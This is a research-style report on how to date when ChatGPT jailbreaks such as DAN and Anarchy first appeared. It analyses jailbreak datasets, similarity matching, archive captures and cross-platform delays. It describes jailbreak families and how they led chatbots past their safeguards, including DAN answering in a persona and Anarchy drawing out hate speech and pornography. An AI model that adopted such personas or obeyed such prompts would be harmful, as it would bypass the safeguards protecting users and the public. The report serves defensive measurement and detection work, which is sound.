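The revised dataset covers 2023 unevenly. The table gives the months of the earliest and latest prompts from each dated source, counting both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks.

| Source | Prompts | Jailbreaks | First and last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT (Reddit) | 176 | 176 | February to November 2023 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius (Reddit) | 654 | 24 | December 2022 to November 2023 |
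| r/ChatGPTJailbreak (Reddit) | 225 | 225 | February to November 2023 |
| ChatGPT (Discord) | 544 | 214 | February to December 2023 |
| ChatGPT Prompt Engineering (Discord) | 278 | 67 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Spreadsheet Warriors (Discord) | 61 | 61 | December 2022 to September 2023 |
| AI Prompt Sharing (Discord) | 24 | 17 | March to April 2023 |
| LLM Promptwriting (Discord) | 167 | 78 | March to December 2023 |
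| BreakGPT (Discord) | 32 | 32 | April to September 2023 |
| AIPRM (website) | 3,930 | 25 | January to June 2023 |
| FlowGPT (website) | 8,754 | 405 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| JailbreakChat (website) | 79 | 79 | February to May 2023 |

Only four of the twelve sources have prompts from December 2022. The earliest prompt of any kind in the first version is from 27 December, 27 days after ChatGPT's release, so a jailbreak from ChatGPT's first weeks will always look newer than it is. By October 2023, only seven sources were still contributing prompts. If a jailbreak first appears in the dataset in a FlowGPT prompt from that month, an investigator can't assume it was missing from AIPRM or JailbreakChat at the time, because the dataset has no prompts from either site after June.

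The prompts from a source can end because its members stopped posting or because the researchers stopped collecting. For JailbreakChat, some evidence supports the second explanation. Piet and colleagues say the site was maintained into 2024, and the Internet Archive saved copies of it until late December 2023. Those copies can fill in the missing months, though they may contain few new prompts. After removing jailbreaks that needed several turns of conversation or had no slot for a request, Piet and colleagues were left with 76 from all of 2023, close to the 79 that JailbreakHub already had by May.

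### Who posted the jailbreaks

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts. About 632 of these (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Someone active on both Reddit and Discord would have at least two accounts, so the number of people may be lower than 803.

Persistent accounts are more useful for dating a jailbreak than accounts that posted only once. If a persistent account posted a polished jailbreak in June, its posts from April may include a rougher draft, which gives an earlier date if it already worked. A one-time poster has no earlier posts to check, and the text may have come from somewhere else. Shen and colleagues planned to anonymise the data before releasing it, to protect the people who wrote the posts, so an investigator would have to find the original post on the platform or in an archive before checking the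 author's other posts.

### The move to websites

In the first version of the paper, Shen and colleagues saw some kinds of jailbreak beginning on Discord and concluded that users were deliberately moving from public platforms to private ones. In the second version, with seven more months of data, they instead reported that from September 2023 jailbreaks increasingly appeared on prompt-sharing websites rather than on Reddit and Discord.

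AIPRM and JailbreakChat have no prompts in the dataset after June, so from September onward the website figures come only from FlowGPT. Its jailbreaks rose from 66 in the first version to 405 in the revised one, an increase that accounts for 46% of the dataset's growth. Two of the six Discord servers contributed their last prompts in September, and the Reddit data end in November. FlowGPT clearly grew, but the evidence that people left the older communities for it is weaker, because part of the apparent shift may reflect which sources were still in the dataset.

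An investigator dating a jailbreak from late 2023 should therefore search FlowGPT as well as Reddit and Discord. A FlowGPT copy might be the first public post or a repost of something older, and the investigator can't tell which from the growth in numbers.

### How reliable the labels are

Platform users, through their tags, decided most of what counts as a jailbreak in JailbreakHub. To test this, the researchers drew 200 prompts at random from those labelled as jailbreaks and 200 from the ordinary ones, and three people classified all 400 independently. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925. Kappa compares how often the labellers agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

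κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the labellers called about half the prompts jailbreaks, any two of them would agree on about half the prompts by chance, and a kappa of 0.925 would mean that they agreed on roughly 96%.

This is good evidence that people can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. But kappa measures whether the labellers agreed with one another, not with the tags, so three labellers who all thought the same tag was wrong would still raise it. The check also couldn't find jailbreaks that the collection rules had missed, because the sample came from prompts already in the dataset.

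Piet and colleagues went through the labels again in 2025, because they needed examples for training a jailbreak detector. They wanted only universal jailbreaks. After removing duplicates they had 2,674 entries, and they sorted them in three steps:

1. They used keywords to exclude 1,036 long role-play stories meant to draw out explicit content. All came from FlowGPT.
2. They searched for phrases typical of universal jailbreaks, which picked out 318 entries. Reading these by hand confirmed 223.
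3. They read the remaining 1,320 and found another 643 universal jailbreaks without a forbidden request attached and 72 with one.

The two counts, 866 and 72, add up to 938. A figure in the "Do Anything Now" paper gives the same counts, but the text gives the total as 900. The researchers dropped 18 entries at a later stage, which would explain only part of the difference. With either total, about a third of the entries passed.

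That result overstates the errors in the collection, because many of the rejected entries were jailbreaks built for a single request. These count as jailbreaks under Shen and colleagues' definition but are useless for a detector aimed at reusable ones. Other entries were mistakes for almost any purpose, including harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, harmless prompts and notes telling users how to apply a prompt.

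The one-third rate can't be applied to the 1,405 jailbreaks either. Piet and colleagues began with more than twice as many prompts from JailbreakHub, 3,219, which they describe as jailbreaks, and they don't explain the difference. The 1,036 FlowGPT stories alone outnumber the 405 FlowGPT jailbreaks in the revised study, so Piet and colleagues must have used a broader selection, perhaps one that included prompts Shen and colleagues had classed as ordinary.

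An investigator dating a single jailbreak will read the text before relying on it, so a wrong label does little harm. Wrong labels matter more in counts over time. If FlowGPT users applied the "jailbreak" tag loosely, some of the growth in the site's jailbreak count in late 2023 may come from explicit role-play prompts.

The cleaned dataset has a different problem, which is that it leaves out some early copies of prompts. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat prompt to the day its votes peaked, so an earlier JailbreakHub copy would have contradicted their timeline. To prevent this, they compared the first 150 characters of the prompts and removed the 18 entries whose dates conflicted. An investigator looking for first posts would need to get those entries from the original JailbreakHub data.

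### The promised updates

In the revised paper, Shen and colleagues said they would make JailbreakHub public and update it twice a year, but there is little sign of the updates. At least two should have come out by October 2025, when *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* appeared, yet that paper still lists 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, the same totals as in May 2024. It could have used an old copy, so this isn't conclusive. Piet and colleagues, writing in April 2025, also describe a dataset that ends in December 2023.

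For a jailbreak from 2024 or later, an investigator will probably have to make a new collection of posts. It makes sense to search the full text of archived posts and comments for distinctive phrases from the jailbreak, and to use tags only to decide where to look first. Checking the matches takes more work, but this search can find jailbreaks pasted into untagged replies.

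## Matching variants and finding the earliest post

An investigator has to decide which posts contain the same jailbreak before searching for the first one. People rarely pass a jailbreak on unchanged. They shorten it, rename its character or add instructions when the developer blocks the old version. An investigator who accepts only exact copies will miss these earlier versions and date the jailbreak too late. It is a worse mistake to accept anything similar, which may lead the investigator to date the jailbreak from an older, different one.

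Researchers group near-identical jailbreak prompts into prompt families and treat each family as one jailbreak. Shen and colleagues call such a family a "jailbreak community". A family's first date is the date of its oldest known member.

### Counting edits

One way to compare two texts is to count the changes that turn one into the other. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that will do it. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1:

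similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Two notes to a neighbour, "Feed the cat at six" and "Feed the cats at ten", have 19 and 20 characters, counting spaces. Turning the first into the second takes one insertion (the "s") and three replacements ("six" to "ten"), so the edit distance is 4 and the similarity is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. A third note, "Give Tom his dinner at 6 pm", may mean the same thing as the first if Tom is the cat, but their similarity is below 0.5 because edit distance finds copied wording and misses paraphrases.

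It can also miss a short draft inside a longer text, because under this formula the similarity can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer one. In Shen and colleagues' data, the main DAN family averages 426 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and a family built around a fictitious "developer mode" averages 934. If a 934-token prompt contained a 426-token one word for word, their similarity would be only about 0.46. Jailbreaks grew longer over 2023, so the early drafts that matter most for dating are the most likely to fall below a threshold.

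Another common formula divides by the combined length of the two texts and gives about 0.63 for the same pair. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its formula, and Shen and colleagues don't specify theirs.

### From pairs to families

Shen and colleagues compared all 986,310 pairs of the 1,405 jailbreaks. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, a threshold they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. This linked about 4,500 pairs, or 0.457%.

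They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the linked prompts into families. It starts with every prompt in a group of its own and moves each one to a neighbouring group if that improves the overall division. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single item and repeats the process. It judges a division by its modularity:

modularity = share of links inside families − share expected if the links were random

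The result was 131 families with a modularity of 0.851. Modularity is the share of links inside families, weighted by similarity, minus the share expected by chance, so at least 85.1% of the weighted links fall inside families. Up to about 15% may run between families, so two prompts can be more than half alike and still end up in different ones.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter little. Three alternatives produced between 127 and 140 families, with modularities from 0.803 to 0.845, although the groupings could differ even where the totals are similar. Shen and colleagues compared the algorithms at a single threshold, so their results don't show how the families, or their first dates, would change at 0.4 or 0.6. High modularity means that the groups are well separated, but a group could still contain more than one jailbreak.

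If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three may join one family even if A and C have little in common. The main DAN family, which Shen and colleagues named "Basic", probably contains such chains. Its average closeness, a measure of how directly its members are linked, is 0.686, compared with 0.975 for the tightest of the large families.

The name "DAN" also covers more than one family. It is among the ten most characteristic words of four of the 11 largest families, which first appear in the data on 8 January, 10 February, 28 February and 9 March 2023. An investigator dating "DAN" could get any of these four dates, depending on which text the developer detected.

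About nine in ten families have fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while larger ones appeared on seven sources and lasted 208 days. The first date of a small family is less reliable because, with fewer copies, it is harder to tell whether the collectors missed an earlier one.

### Comparing meaning

Gasmi and colleagues matched prompts by meaning for their 2025 collection. A language model can convert a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two lists:

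cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of list A × length of list B)

A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

Gasmi and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.85 to identify duplicate prompts. Of 352 candidates, they could process 312 and kept 198 as unique, so matching removed more than a third of the usable prompts. Their threshold isn't necessarily stricter than Shen and colleagues' 0.5, because the two scores measure different things and different embedding models distribute scores differently.

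Matching by meaning can connect the first and third notes about the cat. It could also connect a jailbreak with its translation, if the embedding model handles both languages. But it may merge jailbreaks that different people invented independently from the same idea. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by embedding, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, because both ask a chatbot to play a character. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to distinguish reposts from independent discoveries, but they studied only a single snapshot and left tracking prompts across platforms to later work.

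For dating, it makes sense to use embeddings to find candidates and edit distance to check whether the wording was copied. Someone then has to read the texts. The investigator has to keep the date of every copy, whichever method removes duplicates, because the program may discard the oldest one.

### How the threshold moves the first date

In the running example, a model is released on 1 March, the earliest known post is from 20 March, and the developer learns of the jailbreak on 30 April. Suppose a wider search finds two older, similar posts. The investigator compares every post with the text the developer detected.

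| Date of post | Similarity to the detected text | It is the earliest match if the threshold is | Minimum exploitation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 0.34 | below 0.34 | 56 days |
| 12 March | 0.56 | from 0.34 to just under 0.56 | 49 days |
| 20 March | 0.83 | from 0.56 to just under 0.83 | 41 days |
| 2 April | 0.97 | from 0.83 to just under 0.97 | 28 days |

Loosening the threshold can move the first date earlier but never later, and tightening it does the reverse. Here the choice of threshold doubles the minimum from 28 days to 56 on the same evidence.

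Clustering can add a post to the family even if it doesn't closely match the detected text. If the posts of 5 and 12 March have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, a threshold of 0.5 links them, and the algorithm may put both in the family. The family's first date is then 5 March, although that post has a similarity of only 0.34 to the text the developer detected. Comparing each post directly with the detected text avoids this.

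A reader has to judge whether the 12 March post is the same jailbreak, because no threshold can settle it. This means checking whether the post relies on the same trick in much the same words, and whether anything shows that it worked. If the answer is doubtful, the investigator can report 41 days, counted from 20 March, as the safe minimum and 49 days as possible.

The success of each version has to be checked separately. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) lists versions of DAN with the number of successful attempts for each. Later versions did better, and the most recent succeeded in all 200 attempts. The researchers attribute the weaker results of the older versions to OpenAI gradually learning to block them. A low score in that test therefore doesn't mean that a version failed when its author posted it.

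### When did DAN first appear?

The oldest DAN prompt in JailbreakHub was posted on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. Shen and colleagues found variants in other Reddit forums and on Discord from 9 February. Press and reference accounts date DAN to December 2022.

Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the first guide to creating DAN to 15 December 2022. The guide it cites is a post by u/Seabout on r/ChatGPT. That date is 24 days before the JailbreakHub copy.

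Other sources credit u/walkerspider with the DAN prompt. *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*, an article on the video game news site Kotaku, reproduces their screenshot of ChatGPT answering as DAN. For *Breaking ChatGPT*, Getahun (2023) interviewed walkerspider, a college student who got the idea from other r/ChatGPT users' "evil" versions of the chatbot. Walkerspider recalled posting the prompt in December after about an hour and a half of testing. On the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange, the answer to a question about DAN's origins also credits a Reddit post by "Walker".

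These sources aren't all independent. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* only repeats Kotaku's account, and whoever wrote the AI Stack Exchange answer may have read the press coverage. The interview is the best evidence of authorship, though it relies on memory and doesn't give an exact day.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | Date given by ChatGPT in walkerspider's screenshot | Kotaku |
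| 15 December 2022 | u/Seabout's post on r/ChatGPT | Know Your Meme |
| 16 December 2022 | Another user posts DAN 2.0 | Know Your Meme |
| 8 January 2023 | Earliest copy in JailbreakHub | Shen and colleagues |
| 9 January 2023 | DAN 3.0 | Know Your Meme |
| 4 February 2023 | DAN 5.0 | Know Your Meme |
| 7 February 2023 | DAN has reached version 6.0 | Kotaku |
| 9 February 2023 | Variants begin to appear elsewhere in JailbreakHub | Shen and colleagues |

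Most likely, walkerspider posted the original DAN prompt and Seabout adapted it within a day or so, which may explain the disagreement over the author. In Know Your Meme's transcript, the post credited to Seabout is titled "The Human version of DAN", which implies that another DAN already existed. The same page includes an uncredited prompt in which the user asks for the date and time and ChatGPT answers both as itself and as DAN. This matches Kotaku's description of walkerspider's conversation.

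If so, the dispute doesn't weaken the December date. Seabout's post becomes evidence that the original was public by 15 December, whoever wrote it.

In Walkerspider's screenshot, ChatGPT, answering as DAN, gives the time as 12:32 pm on 14 December 2022. Kotaku calls this the wrong date, because the chatbot had no live access to the web and no information from after 2021. But a pure guess would be unlikely to fall within a day of the reported post. OpenAI may have supplied the current date in instructions that users couldn't see, or the user may have mentioned it earlier in the conversation. An investigator can use the reply to decide which days to search, but it isn't a timestamp. It is consistent with a post dated 15 December, since a post made in America on the evening of the 14th would already have the next day's date in universal time.

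The screenshot is better evidence that the prompt worked. It shows ChatGPT declining to give an opinion on Hitler in its own voice and then giving one as DAN. A screenshot can be faked, but other users began improving the prompt the next day, so they presumably found that it had some effect.

So DAN was almost certainly on Reddit in December 2022, and very probably by 15 December. The exact day and the author are less certain, because none of these accounts gives Reddit's recorded creation time. Pushshift's file for December 2022 should contain both posts. Know Your Meme and AI Stack Exchange also link to the threads they credit. Reddit numbers its posts in order, so the IDs in those links should show which came first.

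Dating DAN from the December post, which is 24 days older than the JailbreakHub copy, narrows the bounds considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI first noticed DAN on 1 February 2023. The minimum exploitation period is 24 days counted from the JailbreakHub copy and 48 counted from the December post. The maximum, counted from ChatGPT's release on 30 November, is 63 days in both cases, so the uncertainty falls from 39 days to 15. This assumes that the same safeguards were in place throughout, which may be wrong, since Know Your Meme reports that OpenAI cracked down on jailbreaks around the time of DAN 3.0.

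A looser definition would move the date earlier still. According to the AI Stack Exchange answer, people were jailbreaking ChatGPT on its first day, and the idea of giving it a split personality came before DAN. If every split-personality prompt counted as DAN, the first post could be from almost any day between the release and mid-December. The answer also mentions an instruction-overriding trick from before ChatGPT, but that can't count as a jailbreak because the model it was used on had no safety filter to defeat.

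### Did the tag rule hide the December posts?

Shen and colleagues' download covered r/ChatGPT in December 2022, but they kept only posts with a jailbreak tag. The earliest prompt they kept from the forum dates from February 2023.

Know Your Meme's transcript of the Seabout screenshot has the word "Interesting" between the title and the prompt, where Reddit displays a post's tag. If that was the tag, the collection rule would have excluded the post even if the archive was complete.

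The wider pattern also points to a systematic cause. According to Know Your Meme, DAN 2.0 came out in December and DAN 3.0 on 9 January, but Shen and colleagues report no variants outside r/ChatGPTPromptGenius before 9 February. A random gap in the archive that might explain one missing post is unlikely to explain a whole missing series.

The tag rule may not be the only cause, since Shen and colleagues also required a standard layout. A program that searches the text of posts would also miss copies of the DAN 5.0 prompt shared as images. People were sharing it that way, according to The Grugq (2023), a security writer's newsletter, and the writer had to use text-recognition software to copy it.

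The tag rule is the most likely explanation for the December posts, and the archived records could confirm it. If Pushshift's copy of a post has a tag such as "Interesting", the rule excluded it. If the copy has a jailbreak tag, the layout rule or the human review is the more likely reason. If Pushshift has no copy, the archive is the cause. The archived tag is more reliable than the one on the live post, which someone may have changed.

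### JailbreakChat and the day of peak votes

Piet and colleagues dated jailbreaks for a different purpose, and their rule gives much later dates. They dated 76 jailbreaks using 188 Wayback Machine captures of JailbreakChat, taken from 26 February to 27 December 2023. The captures list the votes for and against each prompt.

They treated each jailbreak as first appearing on its peak day, the day when it "received the largest amount of net votes" (votes for minus votes against).

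The definition could mean the day with the highest running vote total or the day with the biggest gain. A prompt that kept gaining votes all year would reach its highest total only in the last capture, in late December. The biggest gain better fits their aim of finding when a prompt went "viral", and their model of experienced users, who choose prompts that are still gaining votes.

The choice of rule can change the date considerably. Suppose captures of a prompt show 5 net votes on 1 March, 40 on 11 March, 240 on 21 March and 260 on 31 March. The prompt gained 3.5 votes a day in the first interval, 20 in the second and 2 in the third, so the peak day falls between 11 and 21 March, at least ten days after the first archived copy. If the rule used the running total, the date would be 31 March or later.

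Even the peak is approximate. Some days have several captures and others have none, so Piet and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming that votes changed at a steady rate between captures. In the example, this makes every day from 11 to 21 March look equally busy, and the captures can't show which day was actually the busiest.

The rule suits their purpose of training and testing a program that detects jailbreaks in a chatbot's traffic. They needed a realistic mix of prompts for each day, so they simulated novices and experienced users. Novices pick a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, and experienced users with a probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising. Ten draws a day, with an even chance of either kind of user, produced about 3,000 examples.

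A few early uses hardly matter for that simulation, because the detector has to work when many people start using a jailbreak. A detector trained only on the first month did get worse as the mix changed, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. But an estimate of first use depends on those few early uses. The peak day still gives a latest possible date for the first post, since the prompt was on the site by then, but the first post may have come weeks earlier.

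An investigator can get better dates from the same captures by ignoring the votes and setting A to the first capture that contains the prompt. To date prompts already present on 26 February, the investigator needs an older capture. Piet and colleagues cite a 20 February capture of the site's front page, which may help if it saved the list of prompts.

A prompt was probably public before the day JailbreakChat listed it. Users submitted prompts to the site, which vetted them briefly before listing them, and many had probably already circulated elsewhere.

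### Searching backwards from a candidate

The DAN case suggests a routine for testing whether a candidate really is the first post:

1. Save the exact text that the developer detected, and compare every find with it. Comparing each find only with the previous one lets the search drift to a different jailbreak.
2. Choose several distinctive phrases from different parts of the text, including any odd spellings, and search for each separately. A short early draft may contain only one of them.
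3. Search posts and comments from the candidate's date back to the model's release, whatever their tags. Include forums that the existing datasets left out.
4. Read the candidate's title and replies for signs of a predecessor, such as a version number, the word "patch" or thanks to another user. "The Human version of DAN" is a sign of this kind.
5. Look through the earlier posts of the candidate's author and of anyone the post credits.
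6. Run text-recognition software on images from the same weeks, since the first copy may be a screenshot.
7. Trace press and encyclopedia accounts to the posts they cite, and count accounts that repeat one another as a single source.
8. For each earlier find, record the similarity score, its formula and a reader's judgement of whether it is the same jailbreak.
9. Date the find by the safest timestamp available, and look for evidence that it worked on the model in question.
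10. If the find passes, make it the new candidate and start again from step 2. Otherwise, keep the old candidate and record which archives and dates the search covered, so that someone with access to another archive can continue.

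## How long jailbreaks take to reach public platforms

Even the earliest post doesn't show how long people had been using a jailbreak before someone posted it. No published study appears to have measured this posting lag, P − U. Researchers have measured an easier quantity, the delay between a jailbreak's first appearance on one platform and on another.

### The measured delays

In 2023, jailbreaks usually reached prompt-sharing websites last. In their revised study, Shen and colleagues reported an average delay of 23 days after the first appearance on Reddit or Discord, up from 19.571 days in the first version.

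The average of 19.571 almost certainly comes from only seven of the 74 prompt families in that collection. The first version followed the eight largest families, but one appeared only on Discord, which leaves seven. Dividing 137 by 7 gives 19.571.

The revised version followed the 11 largest families. One, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to reach a website. If the 23-day average covers all 11 families, it would be about 14 days without "Anarchy".

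The 23-day delay applies to jailbreaks that became popular. Smaller families probably differed, because they lasted only 42 days on average, against 208 for large ones, and a delay between platforms can't be longer than the family's lifetime. Many small families may never have reached a website.

### Anarchy: 109 days to a website, 142 to Reddit

Anarchy prompts push a chatbot to give unethical answers, and in Shen and colleagues' tests they worked especially well for pornography and hate speech. The earliest one in the data appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023. Anarchy prompts then reached a website around 21 July and Reddit around 23 August.

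The website was presumably FlowGPT, because the dataset has no prompts from AIPRM or JailbreakChat after June. Anarchy could have reached JailbreakChat in early July without appearing in the dataset. The Wayback Machine's captures of that site would show whether it did.

Some of the delay may have been deliberate, because Discord users asked one another to keep these prompts off public platforms. Nothing shows how many complied. The family was also fairly small, with 18 prompts in the first version, so it may have spread slowly because few people were interested.

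The interpretation of the 109-day and 142-day delays depends on whether the Discord posts were public. Shen and colleagues found their six servers through an open directory and joined them, so other outsiders could probably have read the prompts in April too. In that case, P is no later than 3 April, and the posting lag had already ended when the two delays began. An investigator who searched only Reddit would then calculate a minimum exploitation period that is 142 days too short.

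If the server admitted only approved members, P would be about 21 July, and the posting lag would be at least 109 days, provided somebody had used the prompt successfully by 3 April. The open directory makes it less likely that membership was restricted in this way.

### Why these delays are not the posting lag

The posting lag is the time from a jailbreak's first use, which nobody recorded, to its first public post. The delay between platforms is the time from the first copy that researchers found to the jailbreak's appearance on another platform. Neither can be calculated from the other. For example, if someone first uses a jailbreak on 5 March and posts it on an open Discord server on 12 March, and it reaches Reddit on 20 March, the posting lag is seven days and the delay between platforms is eight days.

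Even as a measure of spread, the recorded delay can be wrong, because researchers may have missed the first copy on either platform:

recorded delay = true delay + days by which the second platform's first copy was missed − days by which the first platform's was missed

Estimates of how long a jailbreak takes to spread can be badly wrong, as they are for DAN. In the JailbreakHub data, DAN took 32 days to spread from r/ChatGPTPromptGenius to other forums. But it was very probably on r/ChatGPT, one of those other forums, 24 days before the supposed first post, which would mean the data have the order backwards.

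Measuring how long a jailbreak takes to reach a platform requires a start date from a source other than the posts. *Something to Talk About* (2026), a study of ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations, had the dates of the attacks. On average, the first Facebook post appeared 2.4 days after an attack and the first Reddit post 29 days after. From the posts alone, a researcher could have worked out that Reddit trailed Facebook by about four weeks, but not how long Facebook trailed the attack. The figures don't carry over to jailbreaks, because patients and staff notice when a hospital's computers stop working, whereas someone who discovers a jailbreak can keep quiet about it.

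The delays between platforms are still useful for planning a search. If the only surviving copy of a 2023 jailbreak is on FlowGPT, an earlier copy quite possibly appeared on Reddit or Discord, and the few weeks before the FlowGPT date are a good period to search first. Those weeks may not be enough, because Anarchy shows that a jailbreak can circulate in one community for months before it appears elsewhere. This also makes a long posting lag plausible for a jailbreak that began in a closed group.

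The 2023 figures are misleading when used to correct the date of a particular jailbreak. Subtracting 23 days from a post's date would add 23 days to the minimum exploitation period without any evidence that anyone used the jailbreak on those days. Some people post a jailbreak within hours of discovering it. The set of platforms has also changed since those figures were collected, because JailbreakChat has closed and Reddit has banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. An estimate can include an assumed lag if the lag is kept separate from the minimum.

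### Long delays are missing from the data

A dataset can contain a delay only if the delay ends before the data do:

longest delay that can appear = closing date − date of first appearance

This is called truncation, and it affected Anarchy. The first version's Reddit data ended on 30 April 2023, 27 days after the earliest Anarchy prompt, and its website data ended on 7 May, after 34 days. Anarchy took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 to reach websites, so it couldn't have appeared in either dataset. Shen and colleagues correctly reported that they had found it only on Discord, but it appeared on Reddit and websites in the next seven months of data.

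Truncation hides long delays most often for recent jailbreaks, because they have had the least time to spread. In an invented example, ten jailbreaks appear on Discord on 1 September and ten more on 1 December. In each group, five take 20 days to reach Reddit and five take 120 days. The dataset closes on 31 December, so it captures all ten delays from the September group but only the five 20-day delays from the December group.

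| First appearance on Discord | Number of jailbreaks | Delay | Arrival on Reddit | In the Reddit data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 5 | 20 days | 21 September | Yes |
| 1 September | 5 | 120 days | 30 December | Yes |
| 1 December | 5 | 20 days | 21 December | Yes |
| 1 December | 5 | 120 days | 31 March | No |

The true average delay is 70 days for both groups. The recorded average is also 70 days for the September group but only 20 for the December group, because a dataset that closes in December can't contain a post from the following March. The speed of spread hadn't changed, but an investigator might conclude from the recorded averages that jailbreaks had begun to spread much faster. The average of all the recorded delays is 53 days, which is also too short.

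In this case the investigator can correct the mistake, because the five slow December jailbreaks are visible on Discord. Each has a delay of more than 30 days. Survival analysis can include these unfinished delays, just as it includes patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial. A simpler method is to compare the share of each group that reached Reddit within 30 days, which is half in both.

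The posting lag is harder to correct. If somebody uses a jailbreak in December and posts it in March, but data collection ends in between, the jailbreak won't be in any public dataset and the investigator won't know it exists. Some jailbreaks never become public, so collecting data for longer wouldn't capture them. Averages calculated from posted jailbreaks therefore tend to understate how long people use a jailbreak before it becomes public.

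### PrompTrend's "first-seen" jailbreaks

Of the 198 prompts that Gasmi and colleagues collected for their paper on PrompTrend, 85 (42.9%) came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from security forums. In the paper's discussion, they describe the 42.9% as Discord's share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but their results give it only as Discord's share of the collected prompts. It therefore doesn't show where jailbreaks begin.

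The researchers would have needed the dates of a jailbreak's copies on the other platforms to show that it appeared on Discord first. They don't report those dates, and their sample is a single snapshot of five months of posts.

Removing duplicates may also have discarded the most useful evidence. If some of the 114 prompts the researchers dropped were copies from a different platform, their dates could have shown which way the jailbreak spread between platforms. The platform recorded for a jailbreak would also have depended on which copy the program kept.

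The shares also depend on where the researchers looked. Searching more Discord servers would probably have raised Discord's share, even if the number of jailbreaks that began there were the same. The system also monitored X, but the breakdown lists no prompts from it. A jailbreak that began on X would therefore count towards another platform or not at all.

Gasmi and colleagues include a diagram, labelled as illustrative, of a hypothetical jailbreak moving from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit. The diagram doesn't match their conclusion that jailbreaks start on Discord and then move to slower platforms. Their introduction mentions delays of weeks or months, but these run from discussion in online communities to formal security testing, so they start after the jailbreak has been posted.

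The 42.9% figure is a good reason to search Discord, but it isn't evidence about the posting lag. PrompTrend checks its sources every hour, so if the researchers kept every copy with its date, they could in future measure the delays between platforms directly.

### Matching chat logs to later posts

A log of conversations with a chatbot can show a jailbreak in use before anyone posted it. Most such logs belong to the developers, but Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million conversations in *WildChat*. They offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them collect and share the transcripts. The logs run from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 and include times, model versions and hashed (scrambled) internet addresses.

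Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined six public collections in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* and found that only WildChat had timestamps over a long period. Two of the others, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, had none.

Software security offers a precedent for this kind of search. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a study of attacks that exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. The researchers started with flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that used them, and searched old records for the first sign of those files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. A typical attack lasted 312 days. That number says nothing about jailbreaks, but the method would carry over:

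1. Choose jailbreaks whose earliest known post is from well after 9 April 2023, so that the logs have a chance to include earlier use. This rules out DAN, which was public months before WildChat began.
2. Separate the exploit from the payload in each logged prompt, since users will have added their own requests. Piet and colleagues had a small language model do this, and it succeeded in 95% of test cases.
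3. Search the logs for distinctive phrases from the posted jailbreak, compare the matches with the post, and read the close ones.
4. Check the chatbot's reply to see whether the jailbreak worked, and note which model gave it.
5. Subtract the time of the earliest successful use from the time of the earliest post.

In the running example, a successful use logged on 5 March would come 15 days before the Reddit post of 20 March. If that post was the first public one, the posting lag would be at least 15 days. The minimum exploitation period would also rise from 41 days to 56, provided the logged model was the one under study. The hashed addresses would help show whether several people had the jailbreak before the post or only one, possibly its inventor.

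The measured lag is too long if the investigator has missed an earlier post, and too short if the first use happened outside the logs, as it usually will have. If the earliest logged use comes after the post, the logs can't be used to measure the lag. That may be common, because Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Exact copies are easy to match, but many of the people who pasted them had probably found them in a post.

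No study found for this report makes this comparison, although several come close. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakHunter*, a tool that compares logged prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with 666 publicly reported jailbreaks by similarity of meaning and overlap in wording. It is meant to help researchers find jailbreaks that users haven't posted publicly. It doesn't check whether a logged prompt is older than the matching post, and it couldn't do so for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

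Piet and colleagues had both posts and logs with dates in the same project. They took conversations from WildChat that they expected to be ordinary, ran the prompts through another model and read the 1,200 prompts that produced toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks among these and relabelled them for their detector, but did not report how the jailbreaks' dates compared with those of the posts.

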